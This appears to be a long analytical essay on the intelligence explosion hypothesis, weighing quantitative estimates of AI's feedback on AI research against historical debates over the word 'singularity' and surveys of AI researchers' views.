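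3. **Response of research effort to capability.** Nobody has measured this term, so they work out how large it would have to be. One extra doubling of effort brings 4.5 points, so the loop sustains itself if 4.5 points are enough to double research effort again. That requires each point to add about 15%.

To compare this with experience, they took two Claude models that are 16 points apart, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. They assumed that the earlier model gave engineers no benefit, and for the later model they used the fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's staff. A fourfold gain is two doublings, so the gain doubles every 8 points, or grows by about 9% per point. The loop needs a doubling every 4.5 points, so its strength is 4.5 ÷ 8, or about 0.56 of the required strength.

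A loop of that strength would still make software improve about 2.3 times as fast as it would from growth in staff and chips alone. Each gain would lead to a further 0.56 of a gain, then 0.31, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 counting the original gain. Progress would slow down if the growth in staff and chips stopped.

The estimate of 0.56 could be too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and because that gain applies to people's work, which is only part of research. Some software improvements help mainly when companies train larger models, so with a fixed stock of chips, better software would add less than 4.5 points per doubling and the threshold would be higher.

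It could also be too low. An average over 16 points hides any recent change, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the benefit per point to be rising. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last 8 points, each of those points added about 19%, which is above the threshold. The strength of the loop depends just as much on the estimate of software progress. The next table shows it for the range of estimates for leading models, from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year, if research effort still triples each year. The lower gains of 1.4 and 2 times come from METR's 2026 survey of technical workers.

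| Reported gain from AI over 16 points | Software improves 2.5-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 0.47 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 2 times | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 1.4 times | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

Only the most favourable combination exceeds 1, and it pairs the fastest estimate of software progress with a self-reported gain that nobody, including Anthropic, takes at face value. So we can be reasonably confident that the loop was not self-sustaining over this period, but we can infer much less about the most recent models.

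Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating how research effort responds to capability by treating a better model as equivalent to more copies of the old one. Older estimates imply that one extra point on the Epoch index is worth 15–30% more AI labour. The effect on total research effort depends on how much of a company's research spending goes on running its AI researchers. If the share is a quarter, even the higher figure adds only 7.5% per point. To reach 15%, the share would have to be at least half. Labs do not publish it. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but if that share started at 0.1%, it would still be only 10%.

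The same estimates can be used to check the trend in the Epoch index. Tripling software efficiency each year adds about 7 points a year, and increasing training compute four- to fivefold each year adds 9 to 10.5. The total, 16 to 18 points a year, is slightly more than the index has been gaining. Ordinary growth in both is therefore enough to explain recent progress. However, AI may already have produced some of the software gains, and data on training compute since 2024 are scarce.

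### Naam's estimate

Naam estimates that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. On the scale used above, that puts its present strength between 0.1 and 0.2. At that strength, the loop would make progress only about 11–25% faster than outside growth alone would.

Much of the apparent disagreement between this and Cunningham and colleagues' 0.56 could come from how much one trusts researchers' estimates of their own productivity. If METR's survey figures replace Anthropic's fourfold gain and software efficiency triples each year, the formula gives 0.14 to 0.28. The loop would then need to be about 3.6 to 7.3 times stronger, a range that overlaps with Naam's.

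Naam's scepticism rests partly on OpenAI's records of real research work. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. If a project needed 20 such tasks in a row and nobody caught the errors, it would succeed about 5% of the time. Naam estimates that the models' 80% time horizon on this research work, meaning the length of task they can complete 80% of the time, is roughly 15 minutes. METR estimated that Mythos Preview could do 80% of coding tasks that take people three hours. Using a rule of thumb that the time horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch index, Naam calculates that GPT-5.6 Sol's should be about four hours on coding tasks, 16 times the figure for OpenAI's research work.

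He concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than benchmarks suggest, though he acknowledges that the tasks are not directly comparable. Researchers may also step in to save time or because they have changed their minds, so the model might have completed some of those tasks without help. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge both success and the time a person would have needed, which adds uncertainty. Still, the comparison shows that long time horizons on benchmarks are poor evidence that AI can run a research programme alone.

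Naam also assumes that a runaway loop would need accelerating returns, and he doubts these will come without a major conceptual breakthrough. He distinguishes five types of self-improvement, from AI that makes human researchers more productive to a runaway climb to superintelligence. He sees real progress on the two most modest types and expects autonomous self-improvement eventually, but thinks it will face diminishing returns. In Jones's growth model, however, growth can run away despite diminishing returns if the AI workforce expands faster than the problems get harder. Naam's case therefore depends on the measured strength of the loop, and he agrees that better data could change his conclusion.

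### The warning by Hinton, Bengio and others

On 28 September 2026, Chan and colleagues, a group of more than 20 researchers, published a paper on what might happen if AI automates its own research. The group includes Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*.

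Chan and colleagues argue that AI is rapidly automating AI research, and that full automation could set off an "intelligence explosion" that compresses years of progress into months or less. One company could then run millions of AI researchers, which would help build better successors and so enlarge the workforce further. They say preliminary evidence suggests that this feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns and the difficulty of automating some tasks.

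Much of the evidence for rapid automation comes from the labs: Claude's share of Anthropic's code, the R&D Automation Index and OpenAI's reports of systems that complete tasks lasting days. Pachocki and Clark work for the companies that produced these figures, so their support is not independent confirmation, although they can see more than outsiders can. They also have motives besides advertising progress. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, around the time OpenAI published its data, Pachocki called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

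The paper is much more cautious about what comes next, saying that "some tentative extrapolations" suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that the researchers consider an explosion far from certain, and think limited computing power, difficulties with automation, diminishing returns and long training runs could prevent it. They want governments to require companies to report how far they have automated research, how fast AI is progressing and how they divide their research spending. Cunningham and colleagues ask for much of the same information, because without it nobody outside the labs can reliably calculate how strong the loop is.

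Chan and colleagues require only that years of progress fit into months, so their intelligence explosion does not have to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capability that becomes infinite in a finite time. Suppose full automation multiplies research labour by 1,000 while the stock of chips stays fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is 0.83, research goes about ten times as fast, and a year's progress takes about five weeks. At 0.71 it takes between ten and eleven weeks. At 0.5 research only doubles in speed, which is too slow to meet Chan and colleagues' definition. A single jump could happen even if the feedback from AI improving AI then proved too weak to keep accelerating progress. But AI would first have to automate nearly all of AI research, and on Anthropic's data it was not yet completing any of it autonomously.

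### The claim that there is no evidence

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, dated 30 November 2025, El Louadi claimed that the record contained "exactly zero instances" of the intelligence explosion Good described. According to the paper, no system had shown sustained, open-ended and autonomous self-improvement. Experiments had produced modest gains that levelled off after one or two cycles, and people had conceived every major new architecture.

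He is still right about autonomy. Agents have designed their own experiments, but people chose the problem and the scoring rules. Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research is below its threshold.

El Louadi's conclusion is stronger than his two lines of evidence support. One is a graph of AI progress with no sudden acceleration. He used a scaling law to predict from the growth in training compute how much the models' error should have fallen, and plotted those predictions instead of observed results. A smooth formula applied to steady growth gives a smooth curve, so the graph could not have shown an acceleration even if one had happened. The Epoch index does measure performance, and its trend became steeper in 2024, although probably not because of AI's own research.

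His other evidence is that annual research spending rose from $52 billion to $250 billion between 2020 and 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached that limit. Rising costs don't rule out an explosion either, as Jones's model shows.

His broader claim that the hypothesis has no empirical support has become hard to defend. In 2025 it was still possible to doubt that AI contributed much to AI research. The labs' figures from 2026 are imperfect, but they support a necessary part of the argument, that AI can do a growing share of the work of improving AI. They don't yet support the claim that each round of improvement makes the next one faster. The lack of an explosion since 1965 is also weak evidence against Good, because he was predicting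 what would happen once a machine could design better machines than people can, and no such machine existed in those sixty years.

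## How futurists and AI researchers use the word singularity

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil claims that technology has advanced at least exponentially ever since evolution began on Earth, because each stage of progress uses the more capable methods that the previous stage produced. He expects this trend to lead to the singularity, which he dates to 2045. Walsh defines the singularity as the hypothesis that people will one day invent machines that can recursively improve themselves, and that this will cause runaway technological growth. His definition doesn't include a date or a long-run trend.

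Many futurists write about the singularity as Kurzweil does, and many AI researchers write about it as Walsh does. To refute Kurzweil, a critic has to show that his trends are unreal or won't last, while refuting the hypothesis as Walsh states it means showing that machines can't improve their successors, or that the improvements won't add up to a runaway increase in intelligence. In the best-known public disputes, the two sides were often discussing different claims.

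### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI asked the panel to address the "myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties, and to consider whether guidelines or policies should constrain autonomous systems. The panel included Margaret Boden, Tom Dietterich, Oren Etzioni and Barbara Grosz. After several months of discussion by email and telephone, the members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA.

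In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, an interim report, the panel's chairs Horvitz and Selman (2009) described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and a large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. They used "intelligence explosion" in Good's sense, associated the singularity with Kurzweil and called it a utopian view. They thought the public, science-fiction writers and futurists dwelt on radical outcomes and overlooked nearer-term problems, such as threats to privacy, malicious software that learns about its victims, and liability for autonomous systems' costly mistakes.

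Horvitz and Selman gave almost no reasons for the scepticism. One subgroup wanted to share with the public the rationale for scientists' "overall comfort", but the interim report doesn't include it. The closest it comes is a remark that AI had made graceful, ongoing progress and that many AI scientists found the pace somewhat disappointing. Slow progress is a reason to expect human-level AI to arrive late, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen afterwards, which is the subject of Good's argument.

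Two of the panel's suggestions are also hard to reconcile. Some members wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" and find out how likely its different forms were. The subgroup also wanted to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely, before anyone had done that research. Thorstad writes that the singularity hypothesis "drew the panel's ire", which makes the members sound more united and more hostile than they were. The interim report is good evidence of what a group of eminent researchers believed in 2009, but the chairs didn't publish the reasoning behind those beliefs, so nobody can check it.

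The 2012 reprint *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* came with two replies. In one, the machine-learning researcher Itamar Arel said he thought the report reflected the frustration of a field still waiting for its breakthrough. He expected the breakthrough might come fairly soon, named deep learning as one promising approach, and warned that dismissing human-level AI could turn out to be a historic mistake. Deep learning did become the basis of today's leading systems, so his guess about the method held up better than the panel's outlook, but this doesn't show that an intelligence explosion will follow.

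Vinge, who wrote the other reply, didn't contest the panel's scepticism. He agreed that AI research was only part of a very large human undertaking, and he thought better collaboration between people and machines was the most important way to secure a good outcome. His answer makes sense given his four routes to superhuman intellect. Two of them, linking people to computers and improving human biology, don't depend on AI research succeeding by itself, so a panel of AI researchers had little special authority to judge them.

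### IEEE Spectrum's singularity issue

The panel met while the singularity was getting a lot of publicity. In June 2008, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum had devoted an issue to it. The issue's introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture* by the journalist Glenn Zorpette, described Good's loop, with each new generation of machines arriving within weeks or days.

He then spent most of the article attacking a different idea, that people alive today will upload their minds into computers and live indefinitely. He wrote that "we all know it's wrong", and accused its supporters of poor neuroscience and careless extrapolation. He also suspected them of choosing dates that suited them, since a conscious computer in 25 years might help someone who is afraid of dying, but one in 400 years would not.

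According to Zorpette, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were confident that machines would one day become conscious, but doubted that uploading would arrive in time for anyone now living. Good's argument requires neither consciousness nor uploading, because his machine only has to design machines well. A reader could therefore accept everything Zorpette wrote about the brain and still believe in an intelligence explosion.

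In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) described how the singularity story extrapolates from exponential growth to superintelligence, nanorobots in the bloodstream and direct communication between minds. He thought the boldness of these claims made people forget to ask whether they were credible. That is a fair warning about any argument that uses a growth curve to predict the future of a whole civilisation, but it has less force against the much smaller claim that AI will speed up AI research.

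Vinge wrote the last piece in the issue. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity* quotes his scenario, in which a research group is exploring variations on its theory when one experiment finally works and transforms the world within hours. He thought this possible partly because malicious software such as the Slammer worm, which spread across the internet in minutes in 2003, had shown how fast code can spread. The worm is weak evidence for his scenario because it shows only that a finished program can be copied very quickly, and Slammer did not improve itself. Vinge also repeated his comparison with the rise of humans among the animals, which is closer to the evidence he needed, although that rise took far longer than a few hours.

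When IEEE Spectrum returned to the subject in June 2017, its editors asked about what machines can do instead of how to avoid death. For *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), they asked Hanson, Brooks, Kurzweil and others whether machines would come to rival people in all areas. As the title indicates, the answers could still differ by centuries.

### Allen and Greaves against Kurzweil

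The most detailed exchange between the two sides took place in MIT's Technology Review in October 2011. In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves criticized Kurzweil's timetable. They granted that a singularity might occur one day, but thought it would be "a very long time coming".

*Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) quotes their first objection, that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is a claim that past rates of progress predict future ones, not a physical law, and that such laws "will work until they don't". They also argued that faster hardware isn't enough, because running today's software faster doesn't make it intelligent. Much better software is needed, and they thought scientists would have to understand human cognition before anyone could write it.

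AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* divides the rest of the argument into three routes to human-level software: understanding the brain in detail, copying it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely to succeed by 2045, because brain science advances irregularly, copying a brain also requires knowing how its parts behave, and AI research wasn't improving exponentially. They called the underlying obstacle the "complexity brake", meaning that as scientists learn more about intelligence, what they have to understand next becomes more complicated.

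Kurzweil replied in the same magazine, comparing technological progress to a gas. Nobody can predict where a single molecule will go, but the gas as a whole obeys the laws of thermodynamics very precisely. He argued that individual projects are likewise unpredictable, while the overall price and performance of computing follow a predictable path. The comparison shows that order can come out of disorder, but physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the statistics of an enormous number of molecules under fixed conditions. Nobody has derived the law of accelerating returns this way, and technology projects are far fewer, influence one another, and operate under changing conditions.

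Allen objected that such laws work until they don't. Kurzweil answered that Allen had confused one technology, such as the vacuum tube, with the whole trend. Kurzweil's answer is a reasonable account of the past, but it doesn't guarantee that another technology will take over next time, as Solomonoff had admitted when he made the same assumption.

Kurzweil's best argument answered Allen's claim that every structure and neural circuit in the brain is unique. Kurzweil replied that the brain's design would then take up hundreds of trillions of bytes, but the genome contains only tens of millions of bytes of design information for about 100 trillion connections. If it contains 50 million, that is one byte for every two million connections, so the genome can't specify each connection and must reuse a limited number of patterns. Experience adds a great deal of information, but Kurzweil pointed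 out that AI systems can learn from experience too.

This answers the claim about uniqueness, but it doesn't show that the brain will be easy to understand, because a short set of instructions can have results that are very hard to work out. The rules of Go fit on a page, and people studied the game for more than two thousand years without finding the strategies that AlphaGo Zero found.

AI Impacts identifies the main weakness in Allen and Greaves's argument. To show that progress won't reach a goal by a given date, you have to know both the rate of progress and the distance left. Suppose that in 2011 scientists had covered a tenth of the distance to human-level software. At two percentage points a year, they would be 78% of the way there in 2045, but at three they would reach the goal in 2041. Allen and Greaves described progress as slow and irregular, but had no measurements that could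 distinguish between these cases.

The complexity brake is another name for the problem that ideas get harder to find. In Jones's growth model, a fast-growing research workforce can overcome this problem. Allen and Greaves were thinking of human scientists, whose numbers grow slowly. Kurzweil could have replied that AIs doing research might multiply much faster, but in the published extracts he defended the trend and the simplicity of the brain. Neither side discussed whether a machine that designs machines would gain more from each improvement than it would need to make the next one.

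Both sides also expected AI to depend more on understanding the brain than it has so far. Allen and Greaves treated a scientific understanding of cognition as a requirement, while Kurzweil hoped that studying the brain's modules would supply methods for AI. Today's language models came mostly from the third route, which Allen and Greaves had considered unpromising. Engineers trained large networks on huge amounts of text without first discovering how people think. This doesn't settle the dispute over 2045, but it weakens Allen and Greaves's main reason for expecting a long wait.

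### Organisations that took the name

Kurzweil's side had organisations and a conference as well as books. Yudkowsky's research group began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and from 2006 it ran a conference called the Singularity Summit. At the 2008 meeting in San Jose, Intel's chief technology officer, Justin Rattner, gave a talk called "Countdown to Singularity". An enthusiastic attendee, writing in *The singularity will go mainstream* (2008), expected that managers would soon reject business plans that left the singularity out. Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped to found, followed in 2009 with a nine-week summer programme on robotics, biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI.

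Singularity University and the Singularity Institute shared a word but had different aims. The university taught people how to use fast-moving technologies, while the institute worried about how to make a self-improving machine safe. People around the institute also did not want to defend Kurzweil's dates. Someone posted Allen's article on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky had founded, under the title *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule*. A commenter objected to the words "on schedule" and called it "bad mental hygiene" to write "the singularity", as though there were only one.

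In December 2012, the institute sold its name and the Summit to Singularity University, and early in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The word "singularity" therefore went to the organisation closer to Kurzweil, while the institute, which was closer to Good, dropped it from its name. The idea kept spreading without the word. Thorstad traces its influence on discussions of existential risk at research centres in Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley, and at the AI company Anthropic. He also thinks it helped move some charitable giving from global health towards preventing catastrophes caused by AI.

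### Readings of the singularity as a religion

Zorpette's title came from an old joke that the singularity is the "rapture of the geeks", after the belief that God will carry the faithful up to heaven. Scholars have made the comparison more seriously. In *Appendix L*, the historian Michael Bess places Kurzweil beside the philosopher Hegel and the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. Each described history as a long struggle towards a final state that redeems past suffering. In Hegel's account the divine Spirit returns to itself, while in Teilhard's and Kurzweil's humanity uses science and civilisation to fill the universe with mind.

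*In the Year 9595*, a column in Scientific American, makes a related complaint. The columnist is suspicious of any prophet who says the biggest event in history will happen in the prophet's own lifetime. He argues that our generation probably isn't special, and he would like to hear a futurist predict the great event for the year 2525 or 7510. This is a good reason to start with a low probability that such an event will happen in our lifetime. An 80-year life covers less than 1% of the past 10,000 years, so without further evidence, a unique event in that period would probably fall outside any given lifetime. But some generations do live through unusual events, and enough evidence can raise a low starting probability.

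Kurzweil responded to comparisons between the singularity and religion in *The Singularity Is Near*. He conceded that his expectations resemble religious ones on the surface, but said he began studying technology trends to time his inventions well, not to find a substitute for faith. George Dvorsky, a futurist who writes for the website io9, was more indignant. In Dvorsky and Naam's *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, he took "great exception" to a journalist's description of the singularity as a faith-based initiative inspired by science fiction. He replied that speculative fiction has often had predictive value, and that technology could escape human understanding and control.

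The religious reading helps explain why Kurzweil's forecast goes so far beyond Good's loop, which doesn't imply that people will live forever, that poverty will end, or that the universe will wake up. It can't refute the forecast, because the origin of a belief doesn't determine whether it is true. A critic who rejects these predictions as wishful thinking still has to address the argument about machines that build better machines.

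### Who counts as an expert

Critics also made expertise part of their case against the futurists. Horvitz and Selman referred to "lay people", "non-experts" and people "outside the AI research community", whom they hoped to educate. Zorpette complained that the science press ran credulous articles about the singularity because some of its supporters had impressive achievements, though usually in fields unrelated to neuroscience or biology.

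The argument was awkward to use against Kurzweil, who had spent decades building systems that recognise text and speech. Markoff (2016) described him as an AI researcher in the same New York Times article that reported that most AI researchers still discounted an intelligence explosion. It was also unclear which kind of expertise was relevant to the question. Zorpette wanted neuroscientists, AAAI chose computer scientists, and Bloom and Jones's work on research productivity came from economics.

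In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that prominent debates about the future of AI are best understood as philosophical disagreements about the history of technological change, more than about the technologies themselves. If so, expertise in neural networks gives a researcher no special authority on whether human-level AI would transform society. Two people could agree about every current AI system, yet one might see the Industrial Revolution as a model for what comes next while the other expects gradual change, as with most inventions.

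This reading fits the dispute between Kurzweil and Allen well, since both accepted the record of Moore's law but drew opposite conclusions from it. It fits the narrower question about AI research less well, because whether Anthropic's models make its researchers twice as productive, or whether small experiments can replace large ones, depends on facts about particular systems. Those facts can't be derived from a theory of history, and the companies that have them aren't neutral experts either.

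### Scientists who believed and a futurist who doubts

Several of the most important writers don't fit a simple division by profession, in which scientists ask about machines and futurists predict dates.

| Person | Profession | Expectation | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Statistician | Ultraintelligent machine, probably before 2000 | A machine's ability to design machines |
| Solomonoff | AI researcher | Research community becomes infinite around 2036, in one version of his equations | The falling cost of computing |
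| Vinge | Mathematician and novelist | Superhuman intellect between 2005 and 2030 | Faster minds making faster progress |
| Walsh | AI researcher | Machines surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but a runaway may never come | Limits on learning and computation |
| Kurzweil | Inventor and futurist | Singularity in 2045 | Long-run trends |
| Naam | Novelist and technology forecaster | Smarter-than-human AI, but much later than enthusiasts think | The difficulty of the problems |

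Scientists gave dates as readily as futurists did. Solomonoff extrapolated a trend, as Kurzweil, the best-known futurist, does. Solomonoff and the roboticist Moravec wrote equations with an infinity in them, while Kurzweil insisted that growth would stay finite. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, also made a large forecast. In a 1994 article in Scientific American, he wrote that robots would inherit the Earth, but that they would be our children.

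Naam did not doubt that machines could in principle become more intelligent than people. In his exchange with Dvorsky, he objected that many important problems require so much computing power that an exponential increase in it brings only steady progress, and he mentioned the falling returns to drug research. He also argued that corporations are already superhuman intelligences that work to increase their own abilities, yet they have never taken off. Corporations are a useful comparison, but they are made of people, whose brains don't improve when the company does. The same difference limited the parody about superteachers.

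Researchers also disagree among themselves. In Popular Science's *What happens if AI grows smarter than humans?*, Yampolskiy defined the singularity as the point when machines have taken over science and engineering and make discoveries too fast for people to keep up. He saw a small version of this in AI research, where so many papers were coming out that experts no longer knew the state of the art. That is a loose use of the word, since people had written nearly all of those papers. Sameer Singh, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, replied that the terms were too poorly defined to study and drew resources away from addressing harm that AI was already causing, such as racist and sexist output. He thought many of his colleagues felt the same.

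Singh's complaint about attention is common. In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson proposed, with some irony, that superintelligent AI and eternal life might be possible within a century but were less likely than his readers supposed, and that war, poverty and disease still needed attention. Naam made fun of people who expect the singularity to take care of their health, the climate and poverty. These are good reasons to keep working on present problems, but they have no bearing on whether an intelligence explosion could happen.

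### Proposals to drop the word

Naam objected that the word "singularity" implies infinity, whereas a machine twice as intelligent as a person doesn't suddenly become infinitely intelligent. Dvorsky answered that nobody was claiming it would. He had understood the word to mean an event horizon, and he expected capability to go from almost nothing to "pretty damned high" in a short time. Naam replied that if nothing goes to infinity, people should stop using the word, because they mean different things by it and it has a quasi-religious aura. Dvorsky agreed to retire it and suggested "Machine Intelligence Explosion" instead.

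Grady Booch, a software engineer and historian of computing, criticized the word "singularity" in an exchange with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, which Marcus published as *AGI will not happen in your lifetime*. Booch found the word imprecise, full of "emotional and historic baggage", and so close to people's deepest hopes and fears that it was hard to discuss rationally. He mocked colleagues who had predicted the singularity for 2045 with "alarming precision". He thought the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for AI that can match people across intellectual work, had the same problem.

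The years of confusion over uploading, infinity and the brain support Booch's diagnosis. But a new word wouldn't end every disagreement. Booch and Marcus both used the term AGI, yet Marcus expected it within a few decades and Booch within a few generations. "Intelligence explosion" is a more useful term than "singularity" because it names a process, and one can ask how fast a process runs. However, it also has several meanings, from years of progress squeezed into months to growth that becomes infinite.

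### The word inside the labs

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used the word in the title of his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that humanity was already "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had begun. He expected the singularity to happen gradually, along a smooth exponential curve that looks steep ahead and flat behind. He called the help AI was giving AI researchers a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", but acknowledged that this was different from a system that rewrites its own code without people.

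Altman's essay combines the three ideas that Yudkowsky had separated in 2007. The event horizon is Vinge's image, the smooth curve is Kurzweil's, and the self-improvement is Good's. They don't fit together well. For Vinge, the singularity was the point where people must discard their old models of the world. Altman claimed that humanity had passed the horizon, yet he forecast what AI would do in 2026 and 2027, which he could do only if his old models still worked. He also didn't mean that Good's machine existed, since people still led the research. His description is closest to Kurzweil's accelerating change, together with the weak claim that AI speeds up AI research for a time. As the head of a company that sells AI, he also had an interest in presenting the change as enormous but easy to live with.

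Vinge predicted that the idea would become more prominent as the event approached, until it was commonplace. Altman's title fits that prediction, but a word can also become common because powerful people find it useful.

Other researchers at the labs have preferred Good's term, "intelligence explosion". Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI were among those who warned of one in September 2026. Outsiders could test their claim if companies reported the relevant figures, and it doesn't involve mind uploading, infinity or a turning point in cosmic history.

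The professional societies had also changed by then. AAAI's report on the future of AI research, published in March 2025 under its outgoing president, Francesca Rossi, covered 17 topics. The video discussions that followed began with AGI, according to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025). Eric Horvitz, who had chaired the sceptical panel of 2008–09 and discussed an intelligence explosion in 2009 as a popular concern, signed the 2026 warning and asked for the data to measure such an explosion.

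## What surveys and interviews of AI researchers show

The AAAI panel of 2008–09 reported that AI researchers were sceptical about an intelligence explosion, but it did not count how many were. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues put the question to a much larger group. In May and June 2016 they contacted 1,634 researchers who had published papers at the 2015 NeurIPS (then called NIPS) and ICML conferences, two of the leading meetings on machine learning, and 352 (21%) replied.

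### Whether the argument is "broadly correct"

Each participant received a random selection of the questions, so only 232 people judged the argument for an intelligence explosion. The organisers have repeated the survey several times since, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the wording. The argument was that if "AI systems do nearly all research and development", better AI "will accelerate the pace of technological progress, including further progress in AI", and that this loop "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster" in less than five years. Participants then answered the question "How likely do you find this argument to be broadly correct?"

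| Answer | 2016 (232 people) | 2023 (299 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 23% |

In both years, 29% of respondents found the argument likely or quite likely. About half found it unlikely or quite unlikely, and not much more than a quarter chose any single answer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the median answer was "about even" in 2016, in 2022 (when 386 people answered) and in 2023. In 2016 the median only barely reached "about even", since the two lowest answers made up half the total.

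AI Impacts ran the fourth wave of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Neither the announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, nor Portfolio's Hungarian news report, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives a result for the intelligence explosion question. Any answers from that wave would also predate the figures that the frontier labs published in 2026.

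The argument in the survey is weaker than Good's. A single jump to ten times the old speed would satisfy it, even if progress then stopped accelerating. It also assumes AI that already does nearly all research, so participants did not have to judge whether AI will get that far. It is closer to what Chan and colleagues mean by an explosion, because at ten times the speed, five years of progress would take six months. The survey's argument is stronger than Good's in one respect, though, because it concerns technology as a whole. A researcher who expected AI to improve explosively while drug trials and factories stayed slow could reasonably have answered "unlikely".

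Other participants got one of two related questions that assume "high-level machine intelligence" exists, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. One asked how likely it was that technological progress would then speed up dramatically, for example tenfold. The median answer was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty, in both 2016 and 2023. The other asked how likely it was that machines would then become vastly better than people at all professions. In 2023 the median answer was 10% within two years and 60% within thirty.

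Grace and colleagues relied on the two-year answers when they wrote that researchers consider explosive progress "possible but improbable." But the thirty-year answers suggest that most researchers expect AI to eventually make progress about ten times as fast. These researchers disagree with proponents of a fast explosion mainly about how long that will take.

### What such polls cannot show

People who answer a survey may differ from those who don't. Grace and colleagues left the subject out of their invitation email so that people with strong views about it would not be more likely to take part. They also compared respondents with a random sample of non-respondents. The respondents had spent fewer years in the field on average (8.6 against 11.1) and had fewer citations (about 2,700 against 4,500). Grace and colleagues considered the differences small, and in their data neither seniority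 nor citations predicted when people expected high-level machine intelligence.

But the views of the other 79% on an explosion are unknown. The figure for all the authors would be 18% instead of 29% if 15% of that group found the argument likely, and 42% if 45% did. The response rate has also fallen, to 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. According to Portfolio, the organisers of the 2024 wave believe that researchers at frontier labs were probably under-represented, because their companies now publish less at the conferences used to find participants.

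The wording of a survey question can affect forecasts more than the choice of respondents. In 2016, participants asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance within 45 years. Others were asked a nearly identical question, when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast was a 50% chance within 122 years. In the 2024 wave, the dates for a 50% chance were 2042 and 2098, still 56 years apart.

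The same problem affects forecasts of the event that is supposed to start the explosion, the automation of AI research. The 2016 participants also estimated when machines could take over particular jobs, including their own. The median for "AI researcher" was 80 years among those who had studied in Europe, 109 among those from Asia and 124 among those from North America. Machines that do every task better than people would also have to be better at AI research, so the same survey contains answers several decades apart about when these researchers expected AI to automate AI research.

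Many respondents may also have hardly considered what would happen after high-level machine intelligence arrived before they were asked about it. In 2016, a third of them said they had thought little or very little about when it would arrive.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to surveys that ask researchers for probabilities. They argue that such surveys treat researchers as people with privileged access to the future and hide how uncertain and varied their views are. In summer 2024 they surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, with a response rate of 7.6%, and asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risks. A few months later, in AI Impacts' 2024 wave, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% probability to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power.

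The two results are compatible, because someone can give a disaster a 10% chance and still worry more about misinformation. They show how much responses depend on whether the questioner raises the subject. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers defend their method by noting that four differently worded questions about extinction or similar outcomes got similar answers. That is a good defence of the extinction figures, but it doesn't apply to the explosion argument. The closest check there is the pair of related questions, whose answers depend heavily on the number of years allowed.

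### Human-level AI and an explosion are separate questions

In 2016, researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. By 2023, that date had moved up to 2047, but the share of researchers who thought the intelligence explosion argument was likely to be correct had not changed.

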